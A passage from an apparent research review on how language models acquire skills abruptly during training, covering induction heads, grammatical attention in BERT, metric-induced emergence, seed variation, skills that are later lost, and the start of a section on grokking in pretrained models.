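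Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. For these models, they could show only that the heads and the benefit from context appeared together, and that some induction heads did more than copy. One also matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. They point out that another change could explain the timing. The models may learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. They also trained each of their 34 models only once.

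*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) later found the same computation in a much simpler setting, a small transformer trained on an artificial recall task. It reduces the transformer to 19 adjustable quantities, three of which grow large and together make up an induction head. The loss drops as these three grow, and removing the other 16 does not delay the drop. The toy task and a language model therefore show the same sudden improvement, produced by the same computation, at least for models small enough for researchers to test directly.

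However, induction heads may be unusually visible. Almost every text repeats names and phrases, so learning to copy improves a model's predictions on a large share of tokens, whereas learning to carry digits when adding affects very few.

### Attention to grammar before grammatical judgements

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found grammatical structure in BERT that, like induction heads, forms within a short stretch of training. They trained the model on books and Wikipedia from three seeds. In each run the loss fell steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, and they traced this fall to two successive breakthroughs.

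In the first breakthrough, some heads began to attend to words that have a grammatical connection to the current one. In "the bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head might link "nests" to the adjective "ugly" and another might link it to the verb "builds". Chen and colleagues measured how often these links matched the grammatical links in sentences whose structure was already known. The score rose abruptly at the start of the fall in loss and then levelled off. The second breakthrough was in accuracy on BLiMP, a test made of pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical. The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

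This is similar to hidden progress in modular addition, where a circuit formed before test accuracy rose. The internal structure changed measurably before accuracy on BLiMP rose sharply. But here the loss was already falling steeply, whereas on modular addition it stayed flat.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the model needed this structure by adding a term to the loss that penalized or rewarded strong attention between grammatically connected words. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds.

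| Treatment of the structure | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

With the penalty on throughout, neither breakthrough clearly occurred. This is better evidence than a correlation would be, and among ordinary runs with different seeds, the strength of the structure did not correlate with performance. Even so, the model without the structure scored well above the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues accept that it represented some of the grammar in other ways. The penalty may also have done other damage, since it discourages the model from taking information from words it needs, whether for grammar or for something else.

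Suppressing the structure made a different breakthrough happen earlier, at around step 6,000. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure competes with some other useful strategy, and that a short delay lets the model develop more of that strategy first. The advantage of a short delay disappeared with longer training. If the penalty lasted too long, the abrupt rise in grammatical attention never happened, and switching the penalty off in the middle of the other breakthrough produced the worst models. In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, by contrast, learning one skill never interferes with learning another.

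### Searching for skills without a list

Induction heads and grammatical attention are computations that researchers already knew to look for. The quantization model is a far broader claim. To see how well it fits language models, Michaud and colleagues examined Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings). They recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens and plotted each token's loss against model size.

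Some tokens improved abruptly at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. The losses did not form two separate groups, which they would have if every token were either solved or unsolved, as in a mixture of parities. These curves compare finished models of different sizes, so an abrupt drop is emergence with scale, not a breakthrough during training.

The theory can account for the gradual curves if most tokens depend on several skills. For example, a model might at first give the word "Lima" a probability of 0.001 after "The capital of Peru is". The probabilities in this example are invented.

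| What the model has learned | Probability of "Lima" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Little about this context | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| A city comes next | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| The city is in South America | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| The capital of Peru | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Each skill removes roughly a third of the loss. If the three skills appear far apart, the curve for this one token already has three steps. With a little noise and only seven model sizes, it will look like a gradual decline, so we cannot tell from curves like these whether the model's skills are discrete.

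Michaud and colleagues then tried to find the skills themselves. They reasoned that if a model uses the same skill to predict two tokens, the loss on both should depend on the same weights in a similar way. They computed the gradient of the loss for each token and the angle between each pair of gradients. They used a standard clustering algorithm to group tokens whose gradients had small angles between them. Because this takes a lot of computation, they used only the smallest Pythia model and 10,000 tokens that it predicted with more than 90% probability. They left out tokens that the model could predict by simply copying from the context.

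Many of the 400 clusters made sense. In most, the model had to predict the same token in every example, usually for the same reason. In a more abstract cluster, it had to continue sequences of numbers, so the correct token varied. For a model trained on TinyStories, one cluster contained commas after time phrases such as "A few moments later". Other clusters had no coherent pattern.

Michaud and colleagues also tested the theory against the sizes of the clusters. Given how loss fell with model size, the theory predicts that cluster size should fall with rank as a power law with exponent $-1.08$. They measured $-1.24$, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. When they applied the same method to multitask sparse parity, where they knew the true exponent to be $-1.4$, they measured about $-1.1$. Because the method was off by about 0.3 on a task with known skills, its results give the theory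 little support when the skills are unknown.

The clusters are also weak evidence about how the model learned, because they come from a single finished model, which could have acquired each skill suddenly or slowly. Each token can belong to only one cluster, so a token like "Lima" is placed in one group even if predicting it depends on three skills.

### Splitting the loss by direction

Kangaslahti and colleagues designed POLCA (Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation) to deal with both problems. It follows each token through training and lets the token belong to several groups. The idea is that different skills may depend on movement in different directions in the space of weights, where a direction is a fixed combination of changes to all the weights. The method has three steps.

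1. **Choose the directions.** At regular points in training, find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, at right angles to all those chosen before. (This is the leading eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.) Discard directions along which the average loss rose over the whole of training, because movement along them is probably oscillation.
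2. **Split each token's loss change.** Between two checkpoints, calculate how much of the change in a token's loss came from movement along each direction. Adding these amounts up over training gives the token one curve per direction.
3. **Cluster the curves.** For each direction separately, leave out the tokens whose loss rose along it, and group the rest by the shape of their curves.

If $b$ is a direction of length 1, $x$ a token in its context and $\theta_t$ the weights at checkpoint $t$, the split is

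$$L(x;\theta_{t+1})-L(x;\theta_t)\approx\sum_b\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle,$$

plus a correction for curvature that turned out to be small. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved along $b$. Suppose the weights move by 0.2 along one direction and 0.3 along another, and a token's loss has slopes of $-0.5$ and $+0.1$ along them. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.10 and the second raises it by 0.03. The token's ordinary loss curve shows only the total, a fall of 0.07.

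Kangaslahti and colleagues checked the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer is one token, and the tokens differ in two relevant ways, their position and whether the model has to carry a one into them. Clustering the ordinary loss curves first largely recovered digit position, because the model learns the positions at different times. It did not recover carrying. Even in the best cluster, only 51% of the tokens involved a carry, which is about the share among all hundreds digits, since just under half of random sums carry into that place.

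The clearest POLCA cluster was 97% carries and held 74% of all the carries the algorithm assigned to any cluster. Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted hidden breakthroughs, which start after the average loss has levelled off. They found them in 35.5% of the POLCA clusters and in none of the clusters of ordinary loss curves. This is the reverse of hidden progress in sparse parity, because here the gradual total loss conceals a sudden change along one direction.

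For English, they trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. They computed 30 directions and kept 26, of which 22 had at least one cluster that they could describe simply by parts of speech. One cluster consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another consisted of noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Lima, the capital". The curve for this second cluster was roughly a mirror image of the curve for noun phrases that look similar but do something else, such as items in a list, so along that direction the model got better at one construction and somewhat worse at the other.

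The curves for single directions changed suddenly at various points in training, while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. Clustering the ordinary curves revealed only breakthroughs at the very beginning of training and one fairly simple skill, completing nouns made of several tokens. Most of the changes in English are therefore not breakthroughs in the usual sense, because the model's predictions for these tokens improved gradually. They are what we would expect if each token depends on several skills learned suddenly at different times. But they are weaker evidence than a drop in the loss itself, because they depend on how we divide up the movement of the weights. English also has no equivalent of the known list of carries to check the groups against. The researchers derived the labels from parts of speech and refined them by hand after looking at the examples.

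### When the scoring produces the jump

An ability can also seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) raises this objection to claims that abilities emerge with scale, but it applies equally to accuracy curves within one training run.

Suppose that the right answer to a question is $L$ tokens long, that the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and that its errors are independent. If only a perfect answer counts, then

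$$\text{accuracy}\approx p^L.$$

The table shows what happens for answers of ten tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but exact-match accuracy barely moves while $p$ rises from 50% to 70%, then climbs from 11% to 90% as $p$ goes from 80% to 99%. A small test makes the early part of the curve look even flatter, because a model with a 0.1% chance of a perfect answer will usually score zero on 100 questions, just like a model that has learned nothing.

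Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Accuracy on adding four-digit numbers seemed to jump with model size, but when they counted wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved smoothly. When they tested on more questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had listed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, had appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice.

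Their argument relies partly on a formula for detecting emergence that can miss an obvious jump. The formula divides the total gain in score by the median gain from one model to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total gain is 85 points and the median gain is 10, so the formula gives 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence. The survey also classifies some tasks, including modular arithmetic, as discontinuous whatever the metric.

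The most direct reply is to look at the probabilities themselves. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scores checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer. Both measures, like accuracy, began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scores small models trained on addition by the highest loss on any token of the answer, which cannot jump unless the loss on some token does. Models trained from different seeds still fell into distinct groups of better and worse performers.

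These results show that thresholds do not explain every sharp change. But a continuous score can also make steady progress look sudden. If the probability of the right token grows tenfold at every checkpoint, from 0.0001 to 0.001 and eventually to 0.1, the loss falls by the same 2.3 nats each time, while a plot of the probability looks flat until the last step. This matters less for a question with four options, where the right one starts near 25%. On the exams, the horizontal axis is a bigger concern. The loss falls more and more slowly during training, so an improvement that looks sharp when plotted against loss may take many tokens.

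A sharp change on a continuous scale may also have an uninteresting cause. For example, a model that already knows many of the answers may learn to respond with the letter of an option. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether a claimed jump remains after changing the metric, the subset of examples or the prompt, and whether a mechanism inside the model explains it.

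Induction heads pass these checks fairly well. The bump appears in the loss itself, it occurred in all the multi-layer models that Olsson and colleagues studied, and in small models they traced it to a mechanism. The steep fall in BERT's loss does not depend on a threshold either. BLiMP marks each pair of sentences as right or wrong, but Chen and colleagues report that the breakthroughs remain under continuous metrics and when plotted against the size of the weights instead of training time.

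### Sharp curves that a search would find anyway

Even with a good metric, researchers who examine enough curves will find some sharp ones. Michaud and colleagues had about 10 million tokens to choose from. If noise made one smooth curve in 10,000 look like an abrupt drop, there would be 1,000 apparent examples of sudden learning. They recognize this risk and suggest training several seeds at each model size to separate real steps from noise.

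Clustering can make the problem worse. If the loss on each of thousands of tokens falls gradually but with random jumps, the average over a random group of them is smooth because the jumps cancel out. But an algorithm that sorts curves by shape will group together tokens that happened to jump at the same time, and the average for that group will have a sharp step. A grammatical pattern among the tokens makes chance a less likely explanation, provided the researchers did not have many possible patterns to choose from.

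The rule for dating breakthroughs does not protect against this, because every curve has a point of greatest acceleration, however slight. For addition, Kangaslahti and colleagues counted a breakthrough as hidden if the cluster's average for this point was after step 1,000 of 10,000. In curves of pure noise the point could fall anywhere, so its average would be around step 5,000, well past the cutoff.

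In a useful comparison, Kangaslahti and colleagues replaced the directions of high curvature with random ones. Only 3.1% of clusters then had a hidden breakthrough, compared with 35.5% for the high-curvature directions, so the criterion does not find late breakthroughs in every set of directions. They infer that random directions miss what the model learns late in training. Alternatively, the loss may be more sensitive to small movements along sharply curved directions, which could produce abrupt changes even if the model is not acquiring a skill. Random directions also yielded a cluster with 90% carries, so the ability to sort tokens by skill is partly separate from the ability to find late breakthroughs.

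The figures for addition are probably somewhat inflated too. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the clustering settings and this type of direction because they worked best on addition, and the 97% is the best result of any cluster. For English, they scaled the same settings to the number of tokens, so they had less opportunity to tune them to the result.

A stricter control would first define a breakthrough as a minimum share of the improvement occurring within a fixed length of training. Researchers could then run the full search on artificial curves with the same overall trend and noise as the real ones but no steps. The number of "breakthroughs" found in the artificial curves would show how many to expect by chance.

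The next step would be to repeat the training with a new seed. Suppose the first run suggests that a model suddenly learns to predict "to" and "from" after an opening clause. The researchers would collect new sentences of this type and compare the second run's loss curves for these words with its curves for other tokens that are equally common and hard to predict. If predictions on the new sentences again improve abruptly and together, selection is no longer a plausible explanation, because the second run played no part in choosing the sentences.

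For induction heads, this test requires only the ordinary loss. The English breakthroughs that POLCA finds don't show up in that loss, so researchers would first have to establish which directions in the second run correspond to those in the first, then repeat the split by direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues also took a checkpoint every 200 steps, and they expect that taking checkpoints this often and calculating curvature may both require too many resources for large models.

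## Order, timing and permanence of skills across models and seeds

Comparing many training runs can show whether a breakthrough was an accident and test predictions from toy tasks about learning in general. In mixtures of parities, networks tend to learn common tasks before rare ones, so language models trained on similar text should acquire skills in a similar order. How long a network takes to master a single parity depends partly on its initial weights, so the timing of a skill should vary with the seed. In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, a network never loses a skill it has learned. Language models match the predictions about order and timing better than the one about permanence.

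### A similar order in different models

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu and colleagues tracked their 91 tasks through the training of ten open models from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Pythia and LLM360), with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They count a task as acquired at the first checkpoint where the model answers more than 80% of the questions correctly. Models generally learned early to copy a string and to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Changing between upper and lower case came next, followed by word forms such as plurals, then tasks that require knowledge, such as translation. The hardest tasks, including many composites, came last or not at all.

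The correlation between two models' rankings of the tasks by time of acquisition shows how similar their learning order was, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. The average over all 45 pairs of models was 0.81. The lowest value, 0.64, was between a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and an OLMo-2 model with 13 billion. Amber and Crystal, two LLM360 models of equal size, had a correlation of 0.87 even though they were trained on very different data mixtures, one oriented towards natural language and the other towards code.

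In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found that models learn in a shared order, without defining any tasks. They examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including models with two architectures other than the transformer. In every model, the predictions came to resemble the statistics of longer and longer word sequences as training went on. This fits Cagnetta and Wyart's finding that a network trained on synthetic hierarchies needs more data to use more distant context.

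Some of the agreement that Liu and colleagues measured may come from tasks that neither model in a pair learned. They rank all the tasks on which a model never reaches the threshold as tied for last, and these seem to include most composites that involve reversing a word. If two models both failed on the same 20 of 100 tasks and learned the other 80 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still average about 0.48, because the same 20 tasks would be last for both. A correlation over only the tasks that both models learned would show how much of the 0.81 is agreement about the order of learning.

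The agreement also depends on the threshold. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison for nine of the models with a relative threshold, which a model passes when it reaches a given percentage of its own best accuracy on the task. The average correlation fell to 0.53 with a 50% threshold and to 0.50 with an 80% threshold, and some pairs had correlations below 0.1. They argue that relative thresholds are misleading for weak models. If a model's accuracy on a task never exceeds 10%, it passes the halfway mark at 5%, which may be luck.

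But a fixed threshold has the opposite weakness, because it mixes when a model learns a task with how well it finally performs. A model that improves early on a task but levels off at 75% counts as never having acquired it. Agreement between the models is therefore strong on when tasks reach a useful level of performance, and much weaker on when each task makes most of its progress. The quantization model doesn't distinguish between the two, because it treats a skill as either absent or complete.

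### Composites that arrive before their components

Liu and colleagues also tested their hypothesis that models never learn a composite task before its components. It held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the models learned the composite before one of its components, and in three they learned it before both. If the order were random and there were no ties, a composite with two components would come last in a third of cases and first in another third. Compared with that baseline, the models tend to learn components first.

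A composite that passes the threshold at the same checkpoint as its component counts as a success, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is. Liu and colleagues put the gap between checkpoints at roughly 20 billion tokens, although twenty checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. With either spacing, a model could learn a composite billions of tokens before its component without the data showing it.

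All three cases in which the composite came before both components involve naming a first letter. The test of this skill alone uses phrases such as "the cat went up the tree", whereas the composites start from a single word, such as "AFGHANISTAN". The simple test may therefore be harder than the matching step in the composites. Frequency may explain other inversions, as in hierarchical parity, where networks often learned a child task before its parent if the child was much more common. Liu and colleagues used existing training runs, so they could not vary how often each skill occurred in the text.

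To look for further evidence of structure inside the models, they averaged each model's internal signals over the prompts it answered correctly, to get one vector per task. They then used the accuracy curves of tasks with similar vectors to predict how accuracy on a composite task would change during training, without using the composite task's own curve. The predictions explained 68 to 84% of the variation over training, depending on the model.

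This success may depend on having very similar tasks to draw on. For example, the method can use the curve for translating a Spanish word into English and capitalizing it to predict the curve for the same task in French. When Liu and colleagues allowed it to use only simple tasks, the average error in predicted accuracy rose by 13.5 percentage points. The curves of composite tasks evidently share something that the curves of simple tasks lack, perhaps the difficulty of chaining two steps. Similar tasks follow similar curves, but this doesn't establish that a model needs the component skills to learn the composite task. Changing the training data would test more directly what determines the order in which models learn skills, and *Logic Before Language* (2026) uses the same tasks to compare models that first trained on formal logic.

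### Seeds that succeed and seeds that fail

Two models can learn skills in the same order but learn a particular skill at very different times, or only one of them may learn it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* measures this variation in small transformers trained on addition, with 200 seeds for each model size. The training sums had up to 35 digits, and the test sums had 40. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could usually add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

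When some models succeed at a task and others fail, steady progress can look like a jump. Suppose successful models score 90% and unsuccessful ones 5%, and larger models succeed more often.

| Model size | Share of seeds that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Small | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Medium | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Large | 90% | 81.5% | 90% |

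A researcher who trains one model of each size may well see accuracy leap from 5% to 90% between two neighbouring sizes, even though the chance of success rises gradually. In the addition experiments, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average and the share of successful seeds mostly rose smoothly. However, the chance of success did change abruptly in one case. Single-layer transformers never learned to add longer numbers, whatever their width, and a group of successful seeds appeared suddenly at three layers. At that depth most seeds did not yet succeed, so a single run per size can greatly overestimate the size a skill requires.

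Pretraining a large language model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so the researchers took two models from the open Qwen2.5 family, replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and trained them further on a mixture of multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and news. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored close to zero because they did not give answers in the required format. At 10%, some copies still scored close to zero, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored around or above 25%. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did so consistently at 10%.

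The same two groups appeared in the loss, so the scoring threshold did not create them. But the groups differ mainly in whether the copies learned to reply with a valid option. All 80 copies also began with the same pretrained weights in their other layers. The experiment therefore shows that chance can decide whether a model relearns a format, but it is weaker evidence about how a model acquires a skill during pretraining.

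In another experiment, the random seed influenced which of two rules a model learned. The researchers trained small transformers on artificial English to turn statements into questions. "My unicorn does move" becomes "Does my unicorn move?", which fits both the correct rule, moving the main auxiliary verb, and a simpler rule, moving the first one. The rules differ for sentences such as "The bird that can sing does fly", where the simpler rule wrongly moves "can". All the training questions fitted both rules, but other training sentences favoured one or the other. Most six-layer models followed the correct rule on nearly all test sentences, but some followed the simpler one just as consistently. Three-layer models scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule reliably.

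### Supplying the missing attention pattern

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how the seed affects ordinary pretraining. It uses Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. For most of training, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart. Four prompts each test one ability: finishing a string of numbers the model has already seen, completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, or working out which of two people received something.

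A model counted as having an ability if it gave the correct token the highest probability. On the prompt with repeated numbers, some of the smaller models never did so, but all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models succeeded earlier on average, but the timing varied between seeds for models of the same size. In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. A plot of probability can make steady progress look sudden, so the curve alone doesn't prove that learning was abrupt.

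To find out what had changed, they compared the first checkpoint that gave the right answer with the one before it. They ran a prompt through the later checkpoint, recorded how much each attention head attended to each token, and inserted these attention patterns into the earlier checkpoint, leaving the rest of it unchanged. The patterns of 16 heads were enough to recover most of the difference in performance. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already turn the right information into the right answer, but its heads did not yet attend to the tokens that held that information. On the repeated numbers, one of the influential heads attended to the previous token and another to the token that the model had to copy, like the pair of heads that performs induction.

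Those 16 heads were chosen because inserting each one's pattern alone raised the probability of the correct token more than inserting other heads' patterns did on the same prompt, so some improvement was to be expected. Choosing the heads on one prompt and inserting their patterns on another would be a more convincing test. There is some evidence that this would work. In the 410-million-parameter models, the heads chosen for different copying prompts overlapped almost five times as much as random choices would.

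Different copying prompts also switched from wrong to right at different times in the same model. If copying were an indivisible skill, all prompts that need it should improve together. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that separate circuits may do the copying and determine when to apply it. Each prompt would then depend on more than one quantum, which the theory allows, but a sudden improvement on one prompt would not show that the model had learned the whole skill.

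Nobody knows the correct attention patterns for natural text, so Baherwani and colleagues designed a toy task in which they are known. The network reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more, each the parity of three input bits. The three positions are fixed for each output, but the network isn't told them, so it has to learn sixteen sparse parities at once. A one-layer transformer learned the outputs in separate jumps with plateaus between them. At one of the jumps, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the three relevant bits. The order in which the outputs were learned varied between seeds, which is unsurprising because all the outputs were equally common and depended on the same number of bits.

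Baherwani and colleagues then supplied the correct attention pattern during training. A head gives each position a score and distributes its attention in proportion to the exponential of the scores. If all 16 scores are equal, the three relevant bits together receive 19% of the attention. Adding 3 to each of their scores multiplies their weight by about 20 and raises their share to 82%. With a bias like this, the plateau disappeared and the network learned the task almost immediately. With eight relevant bits per output, an ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but a network with the bias finished in under 1,000. Nearly all of the training time therefore goes into finding the relevant bits rather than computing their parity.

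Baherwani and colleagues tested a specific explanation in both Pythia models and parity networks by supplying what they believed was missing. Similar learning curves alone would have been weak evidence of a common cause. The test on Pythia could have failed, because better attention patterns would not have produced the right answer if the earlier checkpoint had also lacked a relevant fact or a way to use the information its heads collected.

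The two interventions test slightly different things, though. In the toy task, the bias is present throughout training, so its effect shows that the search for the pattern causes the delay. In the Pythia models, the researchers changed the patterns in a checkpoint without training it further, which shows that the right patterns were missing but not why they took so long to form. Olsson and colleagues partly fill this gap. They changed the architecture of small language models to make induction easier, and the models learned to use their context earlier.

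Another difference is that the relevant bits in the toy task are always in the same positions, whereas an induction head has to find its token by content. It is also unclear why larger models succeed earlier. In the toy task, adding heads helped, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently. But adding layers slowed learning or prevented it. Larger Pythia models have both more heads and more layers, so comparing models of different sizes cannot isolate the effect of either.

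### Skills that disappear again

To date each jump, Baherwani and colleagues assumed that once a model gives the right answer, it will not go back to a wrong one. They could therefore test a checkpoint in the middle of training, repeat this in the later half if the answer was wrong or the earlier half if it was right, and find the jump after about eight tests instead of 154. They report that the assumption held when they checked it. If it failed elsewhere, the method could give the wrong date. For example, if a model answered correctly at checkpoints 10 to 20, failed until checkpoint 80, and succeeded from then on, the search would find only the later success. A model that learned an ability and then lost it for good would count as never having had it.

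Reversals do occur in other tests. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, by Wen, Wu and colleagues, describes an extreme case in OLMo 3 32B, an open model. The prompt contains a few solved problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by a new problem, such as $68-60$. The correct answer is 8, but a model that continued the sequence would answer 4. OLMo's accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy changed smoothly on ten ordinary datasets covering sentiment, topics, mathematics and general knowledge.

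Wen and colleagues' test compares the probabilities of two answers, so it measures which of two behaviours prevails when they conflict. An accuracy of 0% therefore does not mean that the model had forgotten how to subtract. Several of their other tests have the same form. In one, the examples in the prompt label positive reviews as negative, and the model has to follow those labels rather than the usual meaning of the words. In another, true statements sound false and vice versa.

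They also considered less interesting explanations for the swings. They tracked the difference in probability between the two answers as well as accuracy, because a threshold could exaggerate a small change. One further training step barely altered the results, even with a large learning rate, so the last few examples do not determine them. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. The swings also differed between tests. Across checkpoints, performance on two sets of film reviews correlated at only 0.43, and performance on sentiment and topic tasks hardly correlated at all. A checkpoint is therefore not generally better or worse at ignoring misleading patterns.

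Wen and colleagues propose that the two behaviours compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which one prevails. To test the role of data, they continued training one checkpoint on text from stretches in which the model had moved either towards subtraction or towards continuing the sequence. Each selection kept the model's behaviour steady in the corresponding direction, while its behaviour could still swing when the text was chosen at random. This preliminary result supports their account of the data but does not test whether the behaviours compete for limited capacity. Differences between model sizes are consistent with such competition but do not prove it. In the September version of *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 followed the misleading pattern on a letter-counting test throughout pretraining,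 whereas the larger model often gave the right answer.

A small model can learn a rule and then lose it for the rest of its training. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained models with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested them on prompts such as "Sue cried because". The next word should be "she", although "he" is more common in the text overall. In one run, accuracy reached 94% by step 925, fell to near zero by step 3,500 and did not recover. The model still correctly continued "Tom cried because" with "he", and the mix of training text had not changed. Models from two other seeds also learned the rule and then lost it.

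This loss looks more drastic in the scores than in the probabilities. By the end, the three models gave "she" about 0.6 times the probability of "he" on average. A test that only checks which word is more likely can score this modest preference as complete failure. But the model had also changed internally, as information about the gender of the name gradually disappeared from its signals at the point where it had to choose a pronoun.

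Li and Sreedhar found the same pattern in public models. Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters all learned the rule early. The smaller ones then lost it, the smallest most completely, but models with 410 million parameters or more showed no such collapse. This fits the results of Huang and colleagues, in which small networks had the most trouble keeping rare skills.

Frequency seems to matter but does not explain everything. In TinyStories, "she" follows girls' names much more often than in the web text, and models of the same size trained on TinyStories kept the rule in all nine runs. When Li and Sreedhar changed every such "she" to "he" and trained new models, the rule disappeared. But adding examples of the rule to the web text did not preserve it, even when the examples were three times as frequent as in TinyStories.

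### Transient abilities in toy tasks

Toy tasks have also shown that abilities can be temporary. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and their labels. The network had to label the last character in each sequence. It could copy the label from three labelled examples of that character earlier in the sequence. It could also memorize the label, because each character kept the same one throughout training.

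To tell these strategies apart, Singh and colleagues gave characters new labels at random in some test sequences, so memorized labels were useless. In others they left out the matching examples, so the network could not copy. The ability to copy appeared, then faded over millions of training steps as the network slowly came to rely on memorized labels instead. Training loss kept falling throughout, so in this task a network can lose a general ability while still improving on its training data. An earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps and missed the decline.

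Natural text makes such a replacement harder because it often contains names and phrases that a model could not have memorized. Consistent with this, the ability to copy in the toy experiments lasted longer when there were more kinds of characters, and it declined later when there was a moderate imbalance between common and rare characters. Penalizing large weights also appeared to prevent the loss, at least over the length of these experiments. Weight decay, a closely related technique, also favours the general solution in many grokking experiments.

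He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, found a similar reversal in modular arithmetic. They gave a transformer examples of the rule $z=ax+by$ modulo 29, from which it had to infer $a$ and $b$. For instance, if 4 and 5 give 23, and 1 and 1 give 5, then $a=2$ and $b=3$. A six-layer network trained on 256 of the 841 possible pairs $(a,b)$ learned to solve pairs it had never seen, but later lost much of this ability. With 512 training pairs, the ability persisted. Networks with two or four layers did not show the reversal.

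In this experiment the largest network lost the general ability, whereas in Pythia the smallest models lost the pronoun rule. The difference may depend on how much capacity the competing solution needs. Memorizing 256 arithmetic rules takes a lot of capacity, and a larger network has more room for it. Defaulting to "he" takes hardly any, while keeping track of the gender of many names takes more. This is a conjecture, however, and Singh and colleagues found that network depth had no consistent effect on how long copying lasted.

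The language-model studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Ordinary tests and most of Liu and colleagues' tasks measure whether a model can do something when nothing in the prompt favours a wrong answer. By that standard, skills in large models look fairly stable. Liu and colleagues found almost the same agreement between models, 0.79, when they required accuracy to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row. Wen and colleagues mostly test whether a skill prevails over a competing pattern, which can change back and forth while the skill remains available. The pronoun rule is clearer evidence that skills are not always permanent, because small models stopped following it and did not recover.

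All of the OLMo 3 32B checkpoints come from one pretraining run, so it is unclear how much of the swinging depends on chance. If recent data causes the swings, two runs that start from different weights but train on the same text in the same order should swing at similar points, and changing the order should move the swings. Researchers could test this with smaller models.

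## Grokking and trigonometric arithmetic in pretrained models

Small networks that learn modular arithmetic often generalize long after fitting their training examples, and many add by representing numbers as points on circles and rotating them. Researchers have looked for both delayed generalization and rotation in pretrained language models. A language model could have one without the other, because rotation is a method of addition, while delayed generalization is a pattern in how performance changes during training.

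### What counts as memorized

In modular arithmetic, researchers can compare accuracy on training equations with accuracy on unseen ones of the same kind. They can't make this comparison in pretraining, because developers test a model on questions that look quite different from its training text. Li and colleagues therefore had to adapt the definition of grokking in *Grokking in Pretraining?* (ICLR 2026). They studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model whose layers contain many small subnetworks (the experts). A component called the router picks a few experts for each input.

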